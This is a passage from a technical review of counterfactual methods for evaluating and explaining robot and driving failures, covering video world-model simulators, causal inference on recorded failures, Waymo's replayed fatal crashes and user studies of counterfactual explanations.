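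However, the image editor did not change the table's height. The program used the editor to recolour the mat and then zoomed in on the table. The edited images therefore combined two changes, and part of the predicted drop may have come from the new colour.

The researchers also ran the anomaly detector on real photographs of the changed scenes, to test it without the image editor. The rank correlations were 0.6 and 0.8 and the average errors were 20 and 21 points, which was no clear improvement over the edited images. This suggests that the editing was not the main source of error, but the comparison is rough because there were only about 20 real photographs for each condition. For the diffusion policy, the usual threshold flagged most of the changed scenes, so the researchers recalculated the threshold as if the policy's ordinary success rate were 80%.

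A more serious concern is that the method's accuracy depends on two settings the user has to choose, which are how many ordinary photographs to compare with and how many of the nearest ones to average over. Across the settings the researchers tried, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the diffusion policy. Users can't tell which settings work best without running trials in changed conditions, which RoboART is meant to avoid. The correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 are therefore probably optimistic for a new robot.

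The researchers also used the predictions to guide further training. RoboART had ranked blue light, the changed table height and the blue background as the worst conditions for the hybrid policy, so they recorded about an hour of demonstrations (roughly 100) in each. They then continued training on a mixture of old and new data. Success rates in these conditions rose two- to sevenfold. They also rose two- to fivefold under the other colours of light and background, for which the researchers had collected no new data.

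This improvement is useful but is weak evidence that RoboART chose the right conditions. Demonstrations with blue light and a blue background helped the policy with other colours, so 300 demonstrations from other changed conditions might have done as well. Retraining a second policy on randomly chosen conditions would have shown whether RoboART's choice mattered.

### Letting the policy act in predicted video

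RoboART examines only the first image of an episode, so it cannot show whether an arm that starts badly would recover. A world model can predict how the episode continues. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team described such a system in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025). The team further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to generate the frames that follow from the current camera images and the robot's next poses.

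The policy acts on the generated frames in a closed loop for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and decides whether the robot completed the task.

An image editor creates a counterfactual by changing the photograph from the overhead camera. A separate version of Veo 2 then generates matching views for the robot's other three cameras, and the policy starts from these four images.

The team tested versions of its own policy on the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot, with five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials. In ordinary scenes, it compared eight versions of the policy over 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and the simulator ranked them accurately. The team then compared five versions in scenes edited to include a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. It reproduced these scenes as closely as it could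 with real cloths, toys and objects.

For the version that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The team measured agreement with the real trials using two metrics that are common in this field, according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026). The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a rising straight line, was 0.86. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0.06. The MMRV is calculated by finding, for each condition, the largest gap in real success rate among the pairs that include it and that the predictions put in the wrong order, then averaging these gaps over all conditions. With four conditions, swapping just two whose real success rates were 12 points apart would give an MMRV of 0.06.

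These figures are encouraging, but they cover only four kinds of change. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. RoboART's twelve conditions are a better test in this respect, although its predictions were less ambitious.

The simulator also predicted success rates that were too low, an error that correlation does not measure. If a policy actually succeeds in 80%, 60% and 40% of trials in three conditions, and a simulator predicts 40%, 30% and 20%, the correlation is 1 even though each predicted difference between conditions is half the true one. A tester could rely on such a simulator to find out which change is worst, but not whether the robot will still be good enough.

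The team also compared the five versions under each kind of change. Predicted and real success agreed well for scenes with cloths and toys on the table. With unfamiliar objects, every version did badly, so there was little difference between them to predict. In the videos, many of these failures seemed to happen because the arm went for a familiar object instead. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it went for a banana. Arms in instruction-following benchmarks make similar mistakes.

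### Finding dangerous behaviour without the danger

Edited scenes are especially useful where a real test could hurt someone. The Gemini Robotics team generated scenes that contained a hazard, along with instructions that were safe or unsafe depending on what was in the scene. In one scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a human hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen.

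The team then set up these scenes with props, and the physical robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. Because an image editor can add the hand and the scissors, testers can search thousands of scenes and use the real robot only for the few that look dangerous.

The team reported examples but no rates. The examples show that a generated video can reveal a real fault, but a developer would also want to know how many of the predicted dangers are false alarms and how many real dangers the simulator misses. The number of missed dangers matters more for safety. It is also harder to measure, because someone would have to find dangerous behaviour that the videos did not show.

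In this study and the RoboART study, Google DeepMind tested its own policies on its own robots, using image and video generators it had built. Its researchers knew the equipment well and had extensive recordings for training the generators. Another laboratory may get worse predictions for a policy, robot or camera layout that is rare in the generator's training data.

### Evaluators that use a public leaderboard

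Two world models from 2026 avoid part of this problem because they were compared with RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators at several institutions test policies on the same type of robot. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started its video model from the first images of RoboArena episodes and let eight publicly available policies act in it for 30 seconds at a time. Over 4,186 generated runs, the policies' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard. The evaluation took 100 GPU-hours.

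A generated run can fail because the policy made a mistake or because the video contains an error, such as a cup vanishing from the gripper. RoboWorld therefore uses a vision-language model to score each run from 0 to 5, with partial credit for the progress the policy made before the video broke down. The rank correlation fell to 0.922 when a plain success rate replaced these scores.

World models also have trouble predicting failures because robot recordings mostly show successes. To train a model called HF-WM, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, alter the actions in successful recordings, for example by making the gripper open too early or turning the wrist the wrong way. No video exists of what would have happened next, so the training program generates several candidate videos and rewards those that follow the altered actions and pass a checklist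 of physical plausibility, such as whether an object floats without support.

Tu and colleagues tested HF-WM on six policies from RoboArena, each with the same 90 real sessions. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.41 points on average. This is much closer than RoboART or the Veo simulator came, but the task was easier because HF-WM received the first image and the actions from each real session. If an arm missed a cup and reached for it again, the second reach was already among the actions HF-WM was given.

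HF-WM can estimate what a given series of actions achieved. A counterfactual scene has no recorded actions, because the policy would have seen different images and might have moved differently. Only a closed-loop test, such as RoboWorld's, lets the policy respond to the images the world model generates.

### Why ranking policies is easier than predicting a change

The highest correlations come from studies that compared policies in ordinary scenes:

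| System | What the researchers compared | Scenes | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboART | Twelve conditions, separately for two policies | Changed | 0.8 and 0.7 (rank) |
| Veo simulator | Four kinds of change, for one policy | Changed | 0.86 |
| RoboWorld | Eight policies | Ordinary | 0.989 |
| HF-WM | Six policies | Ordinary | 0.983 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the robots, tasks and numbers of trials differ, but there is a good reason to expect this pattern. If some policies are much better than others, a simulator can rank them by reproducing their general competence, and errors in individual scenes largely cancel out over hundreds of runs. To predict how a change affects a single policy, the simulator has to reproduce that policy's response to one particular difference.

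RoboWorld shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Jeon and colleagues used an image editor to move RoboArena scenes into eight extreme settings, including a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility. The policies' scores in these settings correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. Jeon and colleagues take this to mean that their system could evaluate policies before anyone deploys them in such places.

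But no robot had worked in the real settings, so there was nothing to check the predictions against. The correlation shows that the policies ranked in much the same order in the edited scenes as in ordinary ones. That could be because a mine tunnel affects all eight policies about equally, or because the video model failed to reproduce whatever makes a mine tunnel difficult. If a real tunnel made only the best policy fail, an accurate simulator would have produced a lower correlation with the leaderboard.

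*WorldFailBench* directly tests whether world models predict the effect of a change to a scene, but it checks their predictions only against conventional simulators. It uses pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a policy succeeds less often in the second, for instance because an object has moved or turned. Seven world models were tested on whether they reproduced this drop in success rate. In the tests with a two-armed robot, 95.2% of their predictions understated the drop.

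Some of this bias is built into the test, because when the true success rate falls from 100% to zero, the predicted drop can only be correct or too small. Even so, a model that misses such drops will make a fragile policy look robust, which is the worst error in a counterfactual test. In the same benchmark, agreement on success rates did not ensure agreement on the stage of the task at which a policy fails. Even the world model that tracked success rates best was poor at predicting that stage. Such a model could rank policies correctly and still give an engineer the wrong explanation of a failure.

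### How the generated world goes wrong

Image editing can only represent changes that a camera can see. If someone fills an empty can with sand, the arm may drop it, but the picture stays the same, so RoboART will predict no effect. A video model may do no better, because the first frame does not show that the can is heavy. A physics simulator can represent this change easily, since the can's mass is one of its variables.

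Edits to a scene's appearance can also be unrealistic. RoboART's lighting edits recoloured the scene but left the shadows in place, whereas a real lamp would have moved them. RoboART also edited the overhead and wrist camera images separately, so the same trash can could have a different shape in each view. The Veo simulator reduces this problem by generating the other views from the edited one. *ProWorld* (2026) argues that many video evaluators still omit some of a policy's usual inputs, such as multiple camera views and the robot's joint positions.

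Many household tasks take longer than the eight seconds tested, and longer runs leave more room for error. In one Veo video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. Small objects and contact were generally difficult to simulate, and the team had not yet generated consistent video from several cameras for a minute or more.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, studied what makes a video model a good evaluator. They chained 324,000 generated segments into runs of 20 to 30 and compared these with real robot runs. Following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run mattered more than making individual frames realistic. Their scoring scale reflects this by giving 2 points out of 3 to a video with visible flaws but the right outcome, and 1 point to a convincing video with the wrong outcome.

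World models can also wrongly show failed actions succeeding. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated videos with a physics simulator and found that its baseline model generated videos of failed grasps succeeding. A straight line fitted to the baseline's results predicts a success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds. Further training with counterfactual actions cut the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 points. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tried to make a model with a similar flaw more sensitive to failure. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the retrained model recognised 70% of failures late in the run, up from 53%, but these runs were also in its training data. Using the model to choose between actions did not measurably improve a robot's success.

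The Veo simulator erred in the opposite direction, predicting too many failures, so no single correction works for every world model. Even the ranking of policies can depend on a technical setting, such as the number of denoising steps per frame. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models that used only two steps ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots.

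Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that the simulator may also misrank a policy that differs from those the developers used to tune it, because the new policy may reach states that the others never visited or exploit a flaw in the generated video. The risk grows if developers choose policies by their simulated scores. For example, they might choose a policy that succeeds in the video only because cups stick to its gripper, and that would fail on a real robot.

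### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

An inaccurate simulator can still reduce the number of real trials if a tester measures its error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a random selection of them on the robot. In its simplest form, their estimate of the real average is

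(average simulated score over many scenes) + (average of real score − simulated score over the paired scenes)

Suppose a policy scores 0.58 on average in 700 simulated scenes. In 60 other scenes, it scores 0.62 in simulation and 0.50 on the robot. The simulator overestimates the score by 0.12 in those 60 scenes, so subtracting 0.12 from 0.58 gives a corrected estimate of 0.46. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of real trials, but the interval stays wide if the simulator is poor.

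The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts which scenes are hard for this particular policy. If real and simulated scores vary equally from scene to scene, with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above one half. When ρ is below one half, the correction adds more uncertainty than the simulator removes, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

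Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 real objects and a physics simulator. For one policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to get an equally precise result. For a version of π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the method needed just over 20% fewer trials. To get even this much agreement, they matched the random seeds and averaged each simulated score over many slightly different starting positions, because a single attempt can succeed or fail by chance.

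They then excluded the hardest of π0's four starting positions. With the same policy and simulator, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator saved nothing. Its earlier success must have come largely from predicting that one position was harder than the others. Among the three easier positions, it could not predict which objects would cause trouble.

The same formula could estimate the effect of a change. Each scene's score would be the difference between a run with the blue cloth and a run without it, and the robot would have to perform both runs in the paired scenes. The simulator would save real trials only if it could predict in which scenes the cloth reduces performance most. This is harder than ranking eight policies, and a leaderboard correlation of 0.989 does not show that a simulator can do it.

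## Recorded failures and crashes: what observation alone can show

After a robot drops a parcel or a car kills a pedestrian, nobody can rerun that moment with a different action, as a tester could in a simulator. An investigator has only a record of what happened and perhaps data from similar events. No amount of such data is enough to answer some questions about the failure.

### Two packing lines with identical records

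Suppose a robot arm lifts sealed parcels with either a light grip or a firm one. It gets one attempt at each parcel, because a dropped parcel breaks and a lifted one leaves on the belt. The operator chooses the grip by coin toss and records only whether the arm dropped the parcel. Over a million parcels, each grip succeeds half the time. If the arm then drops a parcel while using a light grip, would a firm grip have worked?

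That depends on the parcels. Two quite different packing lines would produce these records:

| Line | Parcels | Light grip | Firm grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half are dry | Holds | Holds |
| A | Half are greasy | Drops | Drops |
| B | Half are soft | Holds | Drops (squeezes the parcel out) |
| B | Half are heavy | Drops | Holds |

If the parcel was dropped on line A, it must have been greasy and a firm grip would have failed too, whereas on line B it must have been heavy and a firm grip would have worked. But the success rates are the same on both lines, as they were in the two simulators of the braking rover, so we could not distinguish the lines even by observing another million parcels.

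Other mixtures of parcels give every answer in between. Let q be the share of parcels that either grip would lift. A firm grip lifts half of all parcels, so the share that only a firm grip would lift is 0.5 − q. A light grip drops half of all parcels, and the chance that a firm grip would have lifted one of those is

(0.5 − q) / 0.5 = 1 − 2q

On line A, q is 0.5 and the chance is 0. On line B, q is 0 and the chance is 1. Measuring q would require trying both grips on the same untouched parcel, which is impossible here. Causal researchers call such a quantity non-identifiable, meaning that models can predict the same results for every possible experiment and still give different values for the quantity.

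The problem shrinks when the success rates are far apart. If a firm grip succeeds 90% of the time and a light grip 50%, then between 40% and 50% of parcels would lift only with a firm grip. After a failure with a light grip, the chance that a firm grip would have worked is therefore between 80% and 100%.

Better records can also help. If the operator had weighed the parcels, the data from line B would have shown that light grips always drop the heavy ones and firm grips always lift them.

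### Assuming a causal model, or doing without one

Researchers usually get around the problem by assuming one particular causal model. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposed a model that can reproduce any probabilities over a fixed set of outcomes. It adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each outcome's probability, and the outcome with the highest total happens. The random numbers, which act as the hidden factors, come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

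To work out a counterfactual, a program draws random numbers consistent with what happened. It keeps those numbers, substitutes the probabilities for the other action, and checks which outcome now has the highest total. In the parcel example, both grips have the same probabilities, so the totals do not change and the arm drops the parcel again. The Gumbel-max model therefore gives "no", which is right for line A and wrong for line B. If a firm grip instead succeeded 90% of the time, the model would give an 80% chance that it would have prevented the drop, the lowest value consistent with the data.

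Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. Under a new action, the outcome can change only to one that the action makes more likely relative to the outcome that happened. With two outcomes, success and failure, the action with the higher success rate never fails where the other would have succeeded. This is plausible for stronger brakes on a dry road but less so for grips, since too much force can also cause failure. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test the assumption.

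They recommend using the model to find episodes that an expert should review. Their example is a simulation of 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Standard estimates and the Gumbel-max counterfactuals both wrongly rated a learned treatment policy above the one actually used. But the counterfactuals also picked out the 10% of patients who had died and who, according to the model, would probably have lived under the learned policy. In one of these cases, the learned policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick recovery because it did not include glucose, a mistake that a doctor with the patient's chart could spot. Counterfactuals could help an engineer review a robot's logs in the same way, even when they are wrong.

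Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, avoid choosing a single model. They calculate the lowest and highest probability that any compatible causal model could give. Let p be the probability of what actually happened, and p′ the probability of the outcome of interest under the other action. With no further assumptions, the limits are

lowest = max(0, (p′ − (1 − p)) / p)

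highest = min(1, p′ / p)

If two grips each succeed half the time, p and p′ are both 0.5, and the limits are 0 and 1. If p′ is 0.9 instead, the limits are 0.8 and 1, as before. Earlier exact methods had to solve an optimisation problem that grew exponentially with the number of states and actions. In five test environments, the formulas were between 4 and 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

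Limits of 0 and 1 are useless to an investigator, so Lally and colleagues normally add two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability. The second is that an outcome that could have happened but did not is no more likely in the counterfactual than it ordinarily is. For the dropped parcel, the second assumption means the chance that a firm grip would have worked is at most one half. This excludes line B without evidence against it. Users can switch off both assumptions if the assumptions do not suit the machine.

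The assumptions often narrow the limits only slightly. In an aircraft-control task, the gap between the limits averaged 0.19 without the assumptions and 0.18 with them. In a grid world with fairly predictable moves, it was 0.10 and 0.08. The gap widened only when the moves became much more random, to 0.65 and 0.55. An investigator can therefore say quite a lot about a fairly predictable machine without guessing its hidden causes. But the method requires a finite list of states and known probabilities for moving between them, and nobody has these for a robot arm that works from camera images.

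### Explaining a failed attempt from simulated experience

A robot that fails at a task can compare its attempt with many earlier ones. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) generated these earlier attempts in simulation. For one task, stacking one five-centimetre cube on another, they simulated 20,000 attempts, choosing the sideways offsets, drop height and cube colours at random.

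The results are causal because the choices were random. If a robot released cubes from higher up whenever its view was poor, and the poor view caused failures, records of its ordinary work would link high drops to failure even if height made no difference.

A program learned a causal Bayesian network from the simulated attempts. The network is a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, together with the probability of each variable's values given its causes. The program found that the offsets and the height affect success but colour does not. To explain a failure, it divides the offsets and the height into intervals, then searches outwards from the failed attempt, one interval at a time, until it reaches a setting with a predicted success rate above 80%.

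In one example, the cube was 1.5 centimetres off centre and fell from 5 centimetres, a setting with a predicted success rate of 58%. Lowering the drop by one interval raised the prediction to 91%, so the program's explanation was that the robot had stacked the cube too high. Moving the cube one interval closer to the centre would also have raised the prediction enough. The program reported the height only because of its search order.

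The 91% describes attempts at the lower height in general, not the attempt that failed. Without further assumptions, the formulas of Lally and colleagues give a chance between 79% and 100% that the failed attempt would have succeeded at the lower height. This range is narrow enough to support the explanation, provided the simulated success rates are right.

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro checked those rates on two real robots, a TIAGo service robot and a UR3 arm. Each made 180 attempts, five at each of 36 settings. The match with the simulation was 71% for the TIAGo and 69% for the UR3. These scores measure how close the predicted success rates were to the observed ones, not how many explanations were correct. Each score appears to be one minus the average gap, which would mean the predictions were off by about 30 percentage points on average, about as much as the difference between 58% and 91%.

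The errors were largest at the greater drop heights. On the real robots, success began to fall at about 2 or 3.5 centimetres, lower than in the simulation. The drop recommended in the explanation above is between 3.2 and 4.5 centimetres, so a real robot that used it might well have failed again. The original failure probably did happen because the drop was too high, but the recommended correction may have been too small.

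In the second task, a robot drops a ball into a plate, a bowl or a glass. The program learned from 800,000 simulated attempts and scored 72% with a real tennis ball. It did worst on the plate, where it predicted far more success than the robot achieved. It also detected that a container's type, height, size and curvature were related but could not determine which caused which, so the researchers set the directions of those links by hand.

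Their follow-up, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), uses the network to predict failures before the robot acts. If the network predicts one, the program looks for a correction. The program can also trace a failure to an earlier action, such as a badly placed first cube that later brings down the tower.

Cannizzaro's Oxford thesis, *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty* (2025), explicitly models the hidden factors in a structural causal model of block stacking. With this model, the program can work out the full three-step counterfactual for a particular attempt, which Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's search does not do.

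The thesis compares three ways of choosing what to blame for a fallen tower. The first finds the single variable whose change would most probably have altered the outcome, the second allows several variables to change together, and the third divides responsibility among them. The program then puts the result into a sentence. The evidence for the explanations is a qualitative proof of concept and a demonstration on a robot. In a separate test of the planning system this work builds on, a real Toyota robot completed four of five stacking trials, but that test did not check whether the explanations were true.

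Counterfactuals can also be used to train robots. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (He, Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) describes one such method, CausalCF, which did as well as or better than simpler versions in 10 of 12 simulated tests.

### Putting a different driver into a fatal crash

Road crashes leave better records than most robot failures because the police investigate them. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) used such records to ask what would have happened if Waymo's automated system had been driving. All the researchers worked for Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service.

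The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, which is within the area where Waymo's taxis operate. They excluded crashes with missing records, crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, and some others, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed how each vehicle had moved, without knowing the purpose of the work or that it was for Waymo. The researchers then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software replacing one driver at a time, for a total of 91 simulations.

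Simply replacing the driver with the software would often have avoided the crash only because the timing changed. If the original driver was speeding and the software keeps to the limit, the software's car reaches the junction later and the two vehicles never meet. The researchers therefore adjusted the starting position of the software's car so that the vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. This makes the test harder, but the simulations can then show only how the software would have handled a similar conflict. They can't establish whether the original crash would have happened with the software driving.

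The results depended on whether the software replaced the driver who made the first unexpected move (the initiator) or the one who had to react (the responder):

| Role of the software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind. In one of the four less severe crashes, a driver turned left across the car's path. The software cut the impact speed from 51 to 29 miles per hour, which lowered the estimated risk of serious injury from 29% to 12%.

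The perfect score as initiator is the less informative result, because it largely follows from the set-up. The human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across traffic without enough of a gap. Software that obeys traffic lights and stays in its lane will not repeat those mistakes. It may make other mistakes, but studying human crashes is a poor way to find them.

The responder results depend more on assumptions about the other road user, who never braked or swerved in the simulations, even if they had done so in the real crash. This usually biases the results against the software, since drivers often brake before an impact. But people also respond to how a car behaves well before there is any danger. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a driver's decision to turn may have depended on the speed of the approaching car. If so, a car at the legal speed might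 have faced a different situation.

The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic and assumed typical sensor performance. The researchers ran each simulation five times and reported the worst result, but the runs hardly differed. Each crash had a single reconstruction, apart from some variation in the timing of traffic lights, so the repeats tested the randomness in the software but not the uncertainty about the crash. The researchers warn that some crashes were close to the boundary between a hit and a miss. Varying the speeds and positions within the limits of the evidence would have shown how many of the 32 avoided crashes depended on the exact values chosen.

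Waymo had an interest in the outcome, and outsiders would need its software to repeat the test. The firm it hired to reconstruct the crashes did not know who the client was, which protects the reconstructions from bias but not the choices Waymo made afterwards. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), which presented the study to the public, reported that the system had avoided or mitigated 100% of the crashes, excluding those in which another vehicle struck it from behind. That is accurate, but the figure is 88 of 91, or 97%, when those crashes are included. The paper cautions against treating its results as a comprehensive estimate of safety.

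### The crashes that are missing from the sample

A collection of human crashes contains only situations that human drivers failed to handle. Suppose people and a computer each crash in 10 of 100 dangerous situations, and their failures are unrelated. If researchers replay the ten human crashes with the computer driving, it will avoid nine of them on average, and so will a person who replays the computer's ten crashes. Each replay makes the new driver look far safer than the one that crashed, although the two are equally safe.

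A fairer comparison uses a second driver whose performance also had no effect on which crashes were sampled. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared Waymo's system with a model of a sober human driver who always watches the road. They again used reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, and considered 16 conflicts in which the system had to respond to someone else's action. The system prevented 12 crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model driver prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

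Any sober, attentive driver would therefore have provided most of the benefit over the original drivers. The machine still has a real advantage, because nobody is always attentive. But a lead of two crashes in 16 is weak evidence that the system reacts better than such a driver, and this study also came from Waymo. The model driver started each conflict with the system's own speed and position, so the comparison covers only what happened after that.

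Near-crashes help fill the gap because they include dangerous situations that people handled well. *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, analyses nearly 3,000 crashes and near-crashes recorded during everyday driving. It concludes that automated systems may struggle with blind turns and hills, traffic moving at mixed speeds, lane changes near other vehicles, and pedestrians hidden from view. It also finds that people are generally good at evasive manoeuvres that depend on understanding their surroundings. These findings are useful independent evidence about where to test, but they do not establish how often Waymo's system, or any other, would crash in those places.

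### Real events, but less control over causes

The simulator experiments that removed obstacles from a track changed one thing at a time, so any different outcome had to come from that change. Replacing a driver changes the car's speed, its lane position, the driver's attention and the braking force all at once. If the crash no longer happens, the replacement prevented it, but nobody can tell which of these differences mattered. The 2026 Waymo study partly addresses this problem by separating the response to a conflict from the driving that led up to it.

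The simulated crashes have the opposite weakness, because some of them may never occur on a road. The Chandler crashes happened, so a system that cannot handle them has a fault that matters. But the alternative version of each crash still takes place in a simulator, which may not model tyres, sensors and other drivers accurately.

When a robot's own policy was in control, investigators can run the same policy again on the recorded sensor data, or on an edited version of it, which they cannot do with a human driver. Soid was used in much this way to test a car's program on a logged crash. But once the policy acts differently, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Investigators then need a model of the world to work out whether the crash would still have happened, and the recording alone cannot confirm that model.

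## Studies with people: do counterfactual explanations help them find faults?

A correct counterfactual is still useless if the person reading it draws the wrong conclusion. To test whether people draw the right one, researchers give them counterfactual explanations of an agent and ask them to find a fault or predict the agent's behaviour. The evidence so far comes mostly from novices, small groups and agents that play games.

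### Finding a planted fault

An early study, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), used Space Invaders, a video game in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. The researchers trained a normal agent and a flawed one that could not see its own ship, and the two scored almost equally well.

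Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent and said which one had a malfunction. They then studied 20 screenshots, each next to an altered version in which the agent was supposed to act differently, with the changes highlighted. For half the participants, a neural network had generated the altered version. The other half saw the closest match from 25 million recorded frames in which the agent had acted differently. Everyone then said again which agent had the malfunction.

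| | Generated images | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flawed agent before the explanations | 17 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Identified it afterwards | 27 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Also named the specific fault afterwards | 18 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The group that saw real frames had the same extra time and second attempt, so neither can explain the other group's improvement. Real frames did worse because even the closest match often differed from the original in many ways, such as extra aliens or a restarted game. For people, it therefore seems more important that a counterfactual is close to the original than that it is perfectly realistic.

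The method was also well suited to revealing this fault. The flawed agent could not see its ship, so the ship never moved in the images generated for that agent, and participants could notice this. A subtler fault, such as giving too much weight to distant aliens, would not leave such an obvious clue.

The generated images may not have been true counterfactuals. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) used the same method to make images for both agents and then fed the images to the agents. The agents took the intended action in only 17% to 18% of cases. This figure may be somewhat low, because each agent normally sees four successive frames but here received four copies of one image. Still, many participants probably found the fault from what the generator left unchanged, without learning what would have changed the agent's decision.

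Zemni and colleagues tested OCTET, their generator of altered driving scenes, on 40 volunteers who were familiar with deep learning. The model predicted from a street photograph whether the car could turn right, and the researchers had deliberately trained it so that cars on the left also affected its answer. All the volunteers studied 16 photographs with the model's decisions, and half also saw a counterfactual for each one. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 people shown counterfactuals mentioned the left side in their written answers, compared with none of the other 20. The effect is large, although seven people missed the fault even with counterfactuals.

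Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) ran the most recent of these experiments, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. They trained agents to control a robot making coffee in a game-like kitchen with a fixed layout, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agents failed or wasted time. Seventy people watched the results and chose the cause from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it. Those who also saw generated images of how the kitchen should have looked for the agent to act correctly chose the right cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others.

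Much of this task is spotting the difference between two pictures. If only one shows the stove, participants can see the answer in the explanation itself. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this makes counterfactual explanations hard to evaluate. The answer would be useful to an engineer with a failed run, but the experiment does not establish that participants could predict the next failure.

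### Predicting what the agent will do

A harder test is to have people predict the model's decisions on new cases without explanations. Zemni and colleagues gave volunteers this test with 12 new photographs. Those who had seen counterfactuals earlier were right 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others, which is barely better than guessing.

In *ACTER* (2024), Gajcin and Dusparic found no measurable benefit from telling people what a car should have done, as well as which action to change. They showed 60 novices ten simulated motorway crashes. They told one group which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead, and the other only which action to change. Both groups then saw nine new crashes without explanations. They identified the right action about equally often (42.6% and 42.2%), and found a correction that worked in 17.0% and 18.5% of cases. Because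 every participant received some explanation, the study did not test whether either kind was better than none.

Counterfactuals may help people more when combined with other information. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes simulated cars that gave different weights to speed, lane changes and the right-hand lane. In the first of two experiments, 115 laypeople judged which of two goals had more weight for a car. They were right 31% of the time after watching ordinary clips, 42% when the clips also showed what would have happened if the car had taken its second choice, and 45% with a chart of how much each goal had contributed to the decision. With both the counterfactual clips and the chart, they were right 64% of the time. A second experiment with 49 people gave nearly the same result for the combination.

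Only one of these experiments used a physical robot. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà left a robot in the entrance hall of a university building, where it tried to start conversations with passers-by. Anyone who came over could take a short test on its screen, which showed a photograph of the robot's last decision. One group read only the robot's decision, such as that it had tried to talk to Person A. A second group also read the reason, such as that Person A was looking at the robot. A third group read the reason and a counterfactual statement, such as that the robot would otherwise have tried to talk to Person B.

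Each participant then predicted what the robot would do if another person were present. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

| What participants read | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 30 | 0.06 |
| Decision and reason | 31 | 0.23 |
| Decision, reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 |

Love and colleagues conclude that the reason helped and that the counterfactual statement cancelled the benefit. Both effects were statistically significant in their regressions, but the averages are less convincing. The second group averaged 0.17 higher than the first and 0.20 higher than the third, and each difference has a standard error of about 0.23. The results show no sign that the counterfactual statement helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

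A program found the reasons by counterfactual search, changing one variable at a time in a causal model until the robot's decision changed. A robot can therefore use counterfactuals to find an explanation without stating them to the listener. The robot in this experiment followed simple hand-written rules, so people might respond differently to explanations of a learned policy.

### Why satisfaction and trust are poor substitutes

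Four of these studies also asked participants how they felt:

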